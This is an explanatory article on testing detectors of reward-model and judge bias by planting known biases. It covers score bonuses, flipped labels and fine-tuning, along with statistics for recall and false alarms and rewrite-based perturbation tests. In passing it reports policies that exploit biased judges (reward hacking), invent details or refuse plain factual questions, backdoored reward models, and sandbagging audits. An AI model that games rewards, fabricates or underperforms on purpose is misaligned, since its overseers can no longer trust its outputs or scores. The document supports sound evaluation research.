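# Testing detectors of judge bias on models with planted biases

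## What a planted bias is and why detectors are tested on one

Developers of language models use other models, called judges, to grade the output. A judge takes a prompt and one or more responses, and returns a score or picks a winner. Some judges are ordinary chat models prompted to grade, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Others are reward models, which output a single number and supply the training signal for the policy, the model that writes the responses. A judge is biased when its scores depend on something other than the quality its developers wanted to measure, such as the length of an answer. A planted bias is one that researchers put into a judge or a policy on purpose, so that they can check a detection method's result against a known answer.

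### How a preference passes from judge to policy

A reward model is a language model with a scalar output attached. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting such models, writes that output as $r = w^\top h + c$, where $h$ is the model's final internal state after it has processed the prompt and response, $w$ is a learned vector and $c$ a constant. The training data are pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and training minimises

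$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Nothing in this loss separates good reasons for a choice from bad ones. If annotators picked the longer answer a little more often than its quality warranted, a reward model that gives points for length fits their choices better than one that doesn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works this out for responses that agree with the user. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the whole procedure described here.) When the reward model is flexible enough to match the labellers' choice probabilities exactly, the direction of their average lean on a prompt fixes the direction of the reward's lean.

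During reinforcement learning, the policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A small bias in the scores can therefore affect the policy thousands of times. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew toward longer responses in the preference data. It also lists other known reward-model biases, including overconfidence, agreement with the user and invented supporting details.

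Which habits grow depends on the judge. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies against two reward models of equal accuracy, one built on Qwen and one on Llama (two families of open models). The Qwen-based reward model scored confident invented specifics above honest uncertainty. Policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Policies trained on the Llama-based reward model stopped answering most plain factual questions, leaving 67% and 98% of them unanswered and typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. In one pairing, their responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The policies already tended to flatter users by adopting their wrong suggestions, but neither reward model scored that above resisting them, and the tendency did not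 grow.

A keyword can spread the same way in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in goblin metaphors in ChatGPT to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without those words. Use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to conversations where users had not selected the personality. OpenAI found the cause only after users had complained about the model's manner and staff had noticed the mentions of these creatures over several releases.

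### Why an ordinary judge cannot measure recall

OpenAI found the goblin quirk, but nobody knows how many comparable quirks remain in the same reward signals. Calculating a detector's recall, the share of existing biases that it finds, requires that number.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ran an automated search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. The search produced 17 candidate biases, from 7 of 20 prompt topics, and 10 of them held up on fresh data. The total number of biases in the model is unknown, and the researchers think they probably missed some. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with human judges, using pairs of responses built to isolate one feature at a time. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. So there are many biases to find, but this kind of test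 can't give the total either, because it covers only the features its designers thought of beforehand.

False alarms are just as hard to count. If a detector reports that an ordinary judge marks down answers that use semicolons, and nobody has reported this before, the finding could be an error or a discovery. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points to two further obstacles: the true quality of an open-ended answer is usually unobservable, and a judge's biases are so entangled that researchers can rarely attribute a change in the policy to any one of them.

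Planting a bias avoids this problem for that one bias. The researchers know they put it in, and they can build a second model without it. Both models keep any biases the original judge had, and those remain unlisted.

### Four ways to plant one

**A bonus on the score.** The most exact method leaves the judge alone and edits its output. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy check each response with a text pattern for one of three attributes (a bulleted or numbered list, a section header, an opening such as "Sure") and add a fixed amount to the reward when they find it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a whole training environment, CHERRL, on the same idea:

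$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the score from a normal rubric judge, $b_{\text{target}}$ is 1 if a second language model detects the target feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main runs). The target features are certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format.

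The researchers therefore know the size of the bias and which responses received it, though if a second model does the checking, it can make mistakes. "Unbiased" only means that nobody has added the bonus. An important limitation for interpretability is that the bonus is added outside the network. The judge's weights and activations are identical with and without it, so a method that reads the judge's internals cannot detect it.

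**Altered preference labels.** Researchers can plant a bias in a judge's weights by changing its training data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took training sets of 15,000 human-labelled pairs and flipped labels to favour long answers (6.56% of labels) or sycophantic ones (4.17%), then trained a reward model on each set. Researchers who do this know which labels were flipped, but they have to measure separately how strong a preference the reward model acquired. Min and colleagues aimed to find the flipped labels, and a method that can do so may still be unable to recognise a biased judge.

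The unflipped labels are not fully reliable. When Min and colleagues ran their method on the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged samples to be mislabelled.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measures the effect of planted preference data. The data favoured a recognisable type of response whenever a document in the prompt contained a trigger. The reward model trained on this data scored that type of response 0.48 higher with the trigger than without it on one dataset, and 0.53 higher on another. For the comparison model, the difference was roughly 0.

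**An instruction in the judge's prompt.** Adding one sentence to a judge's prompt, such as "prefer answers with bulleted lists", can give it a bias. This takes almost no effort, and deleting the sentence gives a comparison model with the same weights. The judge may follow the instruction on some prompts and ignore it on others, so the effective strength of the bias again needs measuring. It is an open question whether a preference from an instruction resembles one from training inside the network, so white-box test results on instructed judges may not carry over to trained ones.

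The last method trains the policy directly, without a judge. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models either on chat transcripts that demonstrate a behaviour or on invented documents that describe it, and confirms that the behaviour is stronger than before fine-tuning. The researchers know what they taught and how often it shows up, but they know less about the form in which the model learned it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and tested it on two sets of cases that differ only in the patient's sex. A model that gives the diagnosis on both sets has learned to give it regardless of sex.

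The training method can also affect detection as much as the content of the quirk does. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way a quirk was trained in greatly changed how easily one white-box tool could recover it, even when the quirk and its measured strength were the same.

Even a clear change in behaviour can have several causes. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog considers a model trained on documents saying that its grader rewards one coding idiom over another. If the model then uses that idiom more, it may be trying to earn the grader's reward. But the documents may equally have changed its estimate of what users want, or just made the idiom more salient.

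### A family built around bulleted lists

One example will serve from here on. Take a reward model $r$ and make a second one that adds a bonus $b$ whenever the response contains a bulleted list:

$$r_{\text{list}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + b \cdot L(y), \qquad L(y) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ has a bulleted list, else } 0.$$

The original $r$, without the planted bias, is the control. Suppose it gives a prose answer 1.2 and a bulleted answer 1.0, and $b$ is 0.5. With the bonus, the bulleted answer scores 1.5 and wins. If the prose answer had led by more than 0.5, it would still have won, so the bonus only changes the outcome of fairly close comparisons.

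Next, train one policy on each reward model, with the same starting point, prompts and number of steps. These four models are a small variant family. Theory gives a clean prediction for the two policies. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and adding $b$ to every bulleted answer multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by $e^{b/\beta}$. If the clean policy uses bullets in 20% of its answers to some prompt and $b$ equals $\beta$, the other policy should use them in about 40%.

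Real training runs can stop far short of that optimum. CHERRL contains pairs of this kind. It used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and tested four biases on each of two datasets. In two of the eight combinations, the policy never picked up the planted bias. CHERRL suggests this was probably because the rewarded behaviour was too rare in that domain for training to find it. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began later where the feature seldom coincided with good answers. In *Behavioral Canaries*, the policy showed only 17% to 23% of the bias measured in its reward model. Training with a biased judge can therefore produce a nearly unbiased policy, so an audit that finds no bias in the policy may be correct even though the judge is biased.

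The clean policy, trained without any bonus, shows what training does by itself. On one CHERRL dataset, the starting model scored 10.3 on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark. The policy trained with the keyword bonus scored 9.5 and the clean policy scored 8.5, so the biased policy's drop from the starting model is not evidence that the bias did damage. On an instruction-following benchmark, the clean policy scored higher than the biased one, 33.3 to 27.3. For the same reason, an untrained base model is a weaker control than a sibling with comparable training. A detector can tell a fine-tuned model from its base by traces of fine-tuning unrelated to the bias.

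A "clean" model has no planted bias, but it may still have biases of its own. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B already has a strong preference for lists on how-to questions, though not on a broad mixture of prompts. If $r$ were that model, a detector that reported a list preference in the clean control would be right, but a naive scoring rule would count the report as a false alarm. A better test is whether the detector reports a larger preference in $r_{\text{list}}$ than in $r$.

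### Where a detector can look

The bulleted-list family offers four places to search.

An auditor with black-box access sees only the judge's inputs and outputs, but can submit the same answer with and without bullets and compare the scores. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations. In a reward model, the natural place to start is the vector $w$, since every internal feature affects the score only through it. To test white-box detectors, the family needs a variant trained on altered labels, because the bonus leaves no trace in the weights or activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes almost all work on judge bias as confined to inputs and outputs.

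The policy's outputs are the easiest evidence to get, and counting the bullets in them is simple. Inferring the judge's bias from them is harder. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function from the difference between a trained policy's responses and those of its starting model, but acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same policy. The policy could also have learned to favor bullets from demonstrations, with no judge involved. White-box tools can examine the policy's internals for a representation of the habit or of the reason for it.

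As of October 2026, no published study appears to score detectors in all four places on one family of biased judges and the policies trained on them. CHERRL has the right models, but the detectors that Wang, Hao and colleagues score use training logs (prompts, responses and visible scores) to estimate when exploitation began. All six scored runs contained exploitation, so the results include no false-positive rate. Wang, Bau and Wallace audit the outputs and internals of their models, but their design has no judge. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) covers the judge's internals, in part through reward models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that inverts their preferences. Comparing kinds of detector therefore usually means comparing across different models, biases and planting methods at once.

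| Study | How the bias got in | What the detector reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy | Bonus on a reward model's score | Sampled responses and their rewards |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Bonus on a prompted judge's score | Logs of the policy's training |
| Min and colleagues | Flipped preference labels | The reward model's gradients on its training data |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Backdoor trigger in a reward model | The reward model's internals |
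| Sheshadri and colleagues | Policy trained on demonstrations or documents | The policy's outputs and internals |
| Wang, Bau and Wallace | Policy fine-tuned to show the behaviour | The policy's outputs and internals |

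## How a detector's recall and false alarms are counted

Give a detector the two reward models from the bulleted-list family without revealing which one has the bonus. It may flag $r_{\text{list}}$, a true positive (TP), or miss it, a false negative (FN). It may flag the clean control $r$, a false positive (FP), or pass it, a true negative (TN). Counting these outcomes over many planted variants and controls gives three rates:

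$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Recall depends only on the models with planted biases, so a study with no clean models can still report it, and a detector that flags every model scores 100%. Clean models are needed to measure the false-alarm rate and precision, which is the share of alarms that are right. Precision also depends on how many biased and clean models the researchers chose to build.

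### What counts as one case

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses the whole model as the unit of counting. In each game, a red team prepared five models, each either benign or a sandbagger (a model that deliberately underperforms on a test), and a blue team tried to tell them apart. To win outright, the blue team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every benign model, and support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

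Other studies count hypotheses, each of which is that a model has one named bias. Suppose a detector checks $r_{\text{list}}$ for 12 biases, including its preference for lists, and reports only a preference for formal language that the model doesn't have. This is a success when counting models, because the detector called a biased model biased, but it is one miss and one false alarm when counting hypotheses.

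The smallest unit to count is a single response, judged on whether it exploits the bias. In CHERRL, the language model that awards the bonus makes this kind of decision for each response the policy writes.

A detector's recall and false alarm rate can be very different for whole models than for single responses. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses. If an auditor reads 1,000 responses from each model and calls a model biased after a single flag, practically every clean model will fail (the chance is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, assuming independent errors). Recall can rise in the same way. A detector that catches only 5% of exploiting answers has a 99% chance of catching at least one in a set of 100, which is enough to flag the model.

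### Checking the labels and setting the threshold

Training a model on a bias doesn't guarantee that it learns the bias. Two of the CHERRL policies never learned theirs, so a detector is correct not to flag them, and counting these cases as misses would understate recall. To confirm that training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of their models on 50 scenarios written to bring out the planted behaviour. A language model rated the responses out of 10, and the researchers compared the share rated 5 or higher with the untrained base model's share.

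This check has to be separate from the detector. If researchers keep only the variants in which the detector finds a bias, recall is automatically 100%. They should also decide which variants to exclude before they run the detector, because dropping the weak ones afterwards raises recall.

Many detectors produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. For the list bias, the number could be the average change in score when an auditor adds bullets to an answer. Because this change will rarely be exactly zero even in a clean model, it is better to measure it in clean controls and set the threshold above nearly all of those values than to set it at zero.

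The number of controls limits how strict the threshold can be. If researchers set the threshold at the highest value among 20 controls, a new clean model from the same source has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it, or about 5%. Reaching 1% this way takes at least 99 controls. Researchers then need further controls to measure the false-positive rate, because the first batch can't exceed a threshold set at its own maximum.

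Models with planted biases can't replace clean models for counting false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned several settings of their tools on 12 of their planted models. This tuning helps a tool bring out evidence of a bias, but it doesn't measure how often the tool would produce misleading evidence about a clean model.

### An invented test with 60 models

The models and results in this example are invented. Researchers plant four biases (lists, section headers, the opening "Sure" and flattery) at five strengths, with two training runs for each combination, which gives 40 variants. They also train 20 clean controls. A detector whose threshold was set earlier on other clean models flags 32 of the 40 variants and 2 of the 20 controls. Its recall is 80%, its false-positive rate is 10%, and its precision in this test is 32 out of 34, or 94%.

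With so few models, each rate needs an interval. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 2 out of 20 it runs from −3% to 23%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

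The interval is about 65% to 90% for the recall and about 3% to 30% for the false-positive rate. If the detector had flagged none of the 20 controls, the upper limit for the false-positive rate would still be 16%, whereas the textbook formula would give an interval of zero width.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods for computing confidence intervals in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no results on 10 to 100 cases. In simulations with 15 cases and success rates from 2% to 98%, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 69% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it 96% of the time.

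The 94% precision would be badly misleading outside the test, because two thirds of the models in it had a planted bias. If a share $\pi$ of real judges has the bias (the base rate), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

With the invented detector's 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate, 1,000 judges would produce these alarms:

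| Share of judges with the bias | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 67%, as in the test | 533 | 33 | 94% |

At a base rate of 5%, only about 30% of alarms are right. Even that figure is uncertain, because precision would be 58% if the true false-positive rate were 3%, and 12% if it were 30%. Nobody knows the base rate for most biases, and it surely varies a lot between them. An alarm about length preference, which is common, deserves more trust than an alarm from the same detector about an odd keyword.

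### Forty variants of four biases

The interval of 65% to 90% assumes that the 40 results are independent, but they aren't, because variants that share a bias tend to be found or missed together. Suppose the detector found all ten variants of each of the three formatting biases and only two of the ten flattery variants. The total would still be 32 out of 40, but the detector would work on formatting and mostly fail on flattery.

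Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with the same problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. He adds a term to the usual squared standard error for every pair of results from the same group, or cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs }(a,b)\text{ in one cluster}} d_a\, d_b.$$

Here $d_a$ is result $a$ (1 for a find, 0 for a miss) minus the overall average, and the sum counts each pair once. When results within a cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as a single observation. Miller's corrected standard error was three times the naive one on one reading-comprehension benchmark and 10% larger on another. In the invented test, treating each bias as a cluster raises the standard error from 6 percentage points to 17.

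But four clusters are too few to rely on this formula. If the detector had found exactly eight of the ten variants of every bias, the formula would give a standard error of about one point, which is far too precise for evidence from four biases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals based on the central limit theorem, as this formula's are, for small clustered samples. It also notes that the Wilson interval assumes independent data, and that its authors knew of no ready-made frequentist method for their clustered case.

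The relevant sample size depends on the claim. The 40 variants are reasonably informative about new training runs of the same four biases, but a claim about a fifth bias rests on a sample of four. If a bias counts as found when the detector catches most of its variants, the detector found three of the four, and the Wilson interval for that proportion runs from 30% to 95%. Reporting recall separately for each bias at least shows which biases the detector catches and which it misses. Reporting it separately for each strength also helps, because an average over five strengths depends on which strengths the researchers picked, and they can raise it by planting stronger biases.

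A detector's errors on clean controls can also be correlated. If all 20 controls come from one base model that already favors lists, a list detector may flag all of them or none, and the 20 controls then provide little more information than one.

### Many tests on one judge

Each control in the invented test received one verdict. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may instead check a judge for a dozen biases, using a significance test for each. Setting each test at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the bias is absent. With 12 independent tests on a clean judge, the chance of at least one false alarm is

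$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

So a detector can have a false-positive rate of 5% per hypothesis and 46% per model.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 12 tests is then run at the 0.42% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also lowers recall. If a standard two-sided test detects a bias 80% of the time at the 5% level, it detects the same bias only 47% of the time at the corrected level, and restoring the 80% takes about 75% more data.

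Less conservative corrections recover some of this loss, though often not much. Arawjo simulated comparisons among 3 to 20 conditions and measured how often each method separated the best condition from all the others. On continuous scores, the Bonferroni correction did so in 39.3% of runs, and Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold step by step as tests succeed, did so in 40.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method did so in 45.5%, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, and allows more than a 5% chance that at least one is false. It may still be the better choice for a search whose results people will check by hand.

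Auditors can also reduce the number of tests by looking for candidates in one dataset and testing only the promising ones on fresh data, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did in their search for reward-model biases. The correction for multiple tests then only needs to cover the candidates that reach the second stage. Informal attempts also count, so an auditor who tries a probe on 12 layers of a network and reports the best one has run 12 tests.

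### Grading answers written in prose

Some detectors write a description of the bias they find instead of answering yes or no for a named bias. Scoring them requires deciding whether a description such as "formats answers like slides" matches a key that reads "prefers bulleted lists". Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model judge the matches, told it to accept only guesses that strongly imply the planted behaviour, and counted a run as successful if any of up to ten guesses matched.

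Adding guesses to a detector's list can raise its recall but never lower it. If each guess had an independent 10% chance of matching the planted bias, a list of ten would include a match 65% of the time. Real guesses overlap, so the gain is smaller, but part of a long list's recall still comes from its length.

Testers can use clean models, which have no planted bias, to measure how much of a detector's recall comes from guessing. One way is to let the detector report that it found nothing and count how often it names a bias anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues told their auditing agent that a planted behaviour existed and encouraged it to submit close to the maximum number of guesses, so under those instructions it would probably accuse a clean model too. The other way is to grade the detector's guesses about a clean model against the answer keys for the models with planted biases. Flattery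 is an obvious guess about any chatbot. If "flatters the user" appeared in 30% of the lists written about clean models, a 50% success rate on the flattery variant would be much weaker evidence that the detector had found the planted bias. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so its success rates measure only recall.

Sheshadri and colleagues left the base model's own quirks in place, so even a perfect grader would mark an accurate description of these quirks as wrong.

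The grader makes mistakes of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes these with two rates: sensitivity $q_1$, the share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the expected measured rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

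In one of the paper's examples, a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A detector whose true recall is 20% would then appear to have 42%, and one with 50% would appear to have 60%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 18. Researchers can correct for this distortion if they know $q_1$ and $q_0$, which they can estimate by having people grade a sample of the same guesses. The sample should include lists from clean models, because a grader that wrongly accepts just 3% of individual guesses will find a match in about a quarter of ten-guess lists that contain none, assuming its errors are independent.

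### When the measuring judge is biased

Tests of detectors often use a second judge, for example to check whether a policy trained on biased scores writes worse answers than a matching policy trained on clean scores. That judge may also be biased, and ordinary significance tests treat its scores as correct.

Arawjo measured how often judge noise and bias produce false positives while developing evalstats, a software package for analysing model evaluations. He simulated comparisons in which the groups didn't differ in quality, and a judge scored them with various combinations of noise and bias. Across nine common significance tests run at the 5% level, the average false-positive rate on raw judge scores was 15% to 17%. He then used real judges on material that people had already rated, and deliberately made the test harsh by taking each group's scores from a different judge. The rates rose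 to between 57% and 97%. They should be lower in a study that uses one judge throughout.

A bias distorts a comparison between groups when it favours one of them, as a length bias does when one policy writes longer answers. A bias that shifts every group's scores equally cancels out.

High agreement with human raters does not prevent false positives. For most measures of agreement on five-point ratings, the false-positive risk in Arawjo's simulations was highest at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers would normally find reassuring, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a very noisy judge's random errors hide its bias, while an accurate judge's random errors are small enough for even a slight bias to become statistically significant. For yes/no scores, higher agreement did lower the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance)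 of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses 860 real student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally considered substantial. A test on the raw judge scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Trained raters had also scored all the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, which was enough to produce the significant result.

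The remedy is prediction-powered inference. People rate a random sample of the items, and the analysis uses the gap between their ratings and the judge's to correct the judge's average over all the items. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \text{mean of judge scores on all items} + \text{mean of (human} - \text{judge) on the sample}.$$

The calculation also includes the uncertainty from the small human sample in the final interval. Subtracting the judge's average error would leave that uncertainty out. With this correction, Arawjo's average false-positive rates fell to between 4% and 6% on both simulated and real data, and the essay comparison gave a p-value of 0.31. The method depends on the sample being random. When his simulated raters labelled a biased selection of items, several of the corrected tests again produced too many false positives.

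The correction applies only to a judge used as a measuring instrument. An auditor comparing the scores that $r_{\text{list}}$ gives to an answer with and without bullets needs the raw scores, because correcting them toward human ratings would remove the bias the auditor is looking for. For the second judge, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per condition. If the judge's scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with those ratings, adding 300 judge scores to 30 human ratings gives about as much information as 47 human ratings.

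## Perturbation tests: changing one attribute and watching the judge's score

A perturbation test checks a judge for a bias specified in advance. The auditor takes an answer, makes a second version that differs in one attribute, and sees whether the judge's score changes. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. The test is black-box and works on both reward models and prompted judges.

### From pairs to a bias strength

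To test the bulleted-list family, the auditor first fixes the attribute and a rule for deciding whether a response has it. A text pattern is enough to detect lists, but a person or another language model has to judge flattery or a confident tone. A person or a search program also has to propose the attribute.

Next, the auditor collects prompts and responses, and usually asks a language model to rewrite each response by adding or removing bullets and changing nothing else. The auditor then uses the rule to check whether the rewriter complied. If the rewriter left the bullets unchanged in 10% of pairs, a planted bonus of 0.5 would look like 0.45.

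The judge then scores both versions, and the average difference is the bias strength:

$$\Delta_A(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[R(x_i, y_i^{A}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\neg A})\Big].$$

Here $y_i^{A}$ is the version with attribute $A$ and $y_i^{\neg A}$ the version without it. The result is in the reward model's own units, which mean little outside that model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured the average gap between better and worse responses for seven reward models. It was 1.44 for one and 9.15 for another, so a preference of 0.5 for lists would be about a third of the average gap in the first model and about 5% of it in the second. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the scores makes models easier to compare.

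Some judges only pick a winner. For these, the equivalent measure is the win rate of the version with the attribute:

$$W_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i^{A}\text{ to } y_i^{\neg A}\big],$$

with ties counted as one half. The judge should see each pair in both orders. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

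*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used both measures on 1,000 prompts. Its reward model scored the version containing the keyword "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs. The average score was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it.

A win rate is a poor measure of the size of a bias because it also depends on how much the two versions differ in other ways. Suppose those small differences shift the score by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero. A bonus of 0.5 then produces a win rate of 69% if the shifts have a standard deviation of 1, and 98% if it is 0.25. A more careful rewriter therefore raises the win rate even when the bias is unchanged, which makes win rates from different studies hard to compare.

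The last step is to compare the result with the clean sibling's. If $r_{\text{list}}$ and $r$ score exactly the same texts, and every pair differs in bullets, then

$$\Delta_A(r_{\text{list}}) - \Delta_A(r) = b.$$

Subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels everything the two have in common, including any bias toward lists that $r$ already had. But an auditor of a real judge has no clean version to subtract, so a fair test gives the detector one model at a time.

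Smaller biases take more pairs to detect. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 30 pairs to detect an average difference of 0.5 four times out of five, and almost 800 to detect 0.1. With that many pairs, small preferences in clean models also become statistically significant, which is another reason not to set the threshold at zero.

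### A rewriter that changes too much

An auditor could skip the rewriting and subtract the average score of existing responses without lists from the average score of those with lists. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive estimator. It measures a correlation, so if people who write lists also proofread, a judge that rewards clean spelling will seem to reward lists.

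Rewriting each response keeps its author and topic fixed, but the rewriter also makes changes that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which also corrected typos. In one of their examples, a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, so correcting the typos had caused the whole increase. Comparing only the first two versions would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalises opening vowels by 2 points.

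RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) turns this check into a method. It rewrites every response twice and leaves the original out of the comparison. Write $\text{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. The estimate for one response is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the attribute,}\\[4pt] R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

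and the average of $\delta_i$ over all responses estimates the bias strength. Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both should have their typos corrected.

In the bulleted-list family, for example, suppose the clean model $r$ gives a bulleted answer 5.0, so $r_{\text{list}}$, with its bonus of 0.5, gives it 5.5. The rewriter's first pass also polishes the text, which adds 0.4 to both models' scores, and its second pass polishes it no further.

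| Text | Score from $r$ | Score from $r_{\text{list}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with bullets | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| First rewrite, bullets removed | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Second rewrite, bullets restored | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Single-rewrite estimate (original minus first rewrite) | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Double-rewrite estimate (second rewrite minus first) | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The single rewrite measures a bias of 0.1 in $r_{\text{list}}$ (5.5 against 5.4), missing most of the planted bias. It also falsely makes the clean model appear to dislike lists. The double rewrite produces the right result for both.

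If the original answer is prose, the single-rewrite error has the opposite sign. The first rewrite adds both bullets and polish, so the estimate for $r_{\text{list}}$ is 5.9 − 5.0 = 0.9. In a dataset with equal numbers of bulleted and prose originals, the errors cancel and the average estimate is the correct 0.5, provided both kinds need the same amount of polishing. The single rewrite is therefore least reliable when the attribute is correlated with how carefully the original answers were written.

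Subtracting the clean sibling's result also corrects the single rewrite's result in this example, because 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5. The correction is exact when the planted bias is a bonus added to the score. It is only approximate if the bias is planted by retraining the judge on altered labels and this also changes how much the judge values polish, as it may.

### What the double rewrite assumes

The method depends on two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whether it is adding the attribute or removing it, and on the second pass as on the first. The other is that the judge's score is a sum,

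$$R = g(\text{attribute, fixed content}) + h(\text{side effects}),$$

so that the value of polish doesn't depend on whether the answer has bullets. The expected value of $h$ is then the same for both rewrites and drops out of the difference, which leaves the effect of the attribute. In the single-rewrite estimate, the original text's own $h$ remains.

The first assumption is easy to break. If the rewriter in the example improved the text by another 0.4 on its second pass, the restored list would score 6.3 and the estimate would be 0.9. If turning bullets into prose adds linking phrases worth 0.2, and turning prose into bullets removes them, the double rewrite gives an estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.5, however many pairs the auditor collects. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under their assumptions, but they present these as sufficient conditions, to show that the approach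 can work at all.

An auditor can check part of this with a third rewrite that removes the bullets again. In the example, that rewrite should score 5.4, like the first. If the rewriter keeps polishing the text, the third rewrite would score 6.2. This check wouldn't catch the linking phrases, since both prose versions have them, so someone still has to read the pairs.

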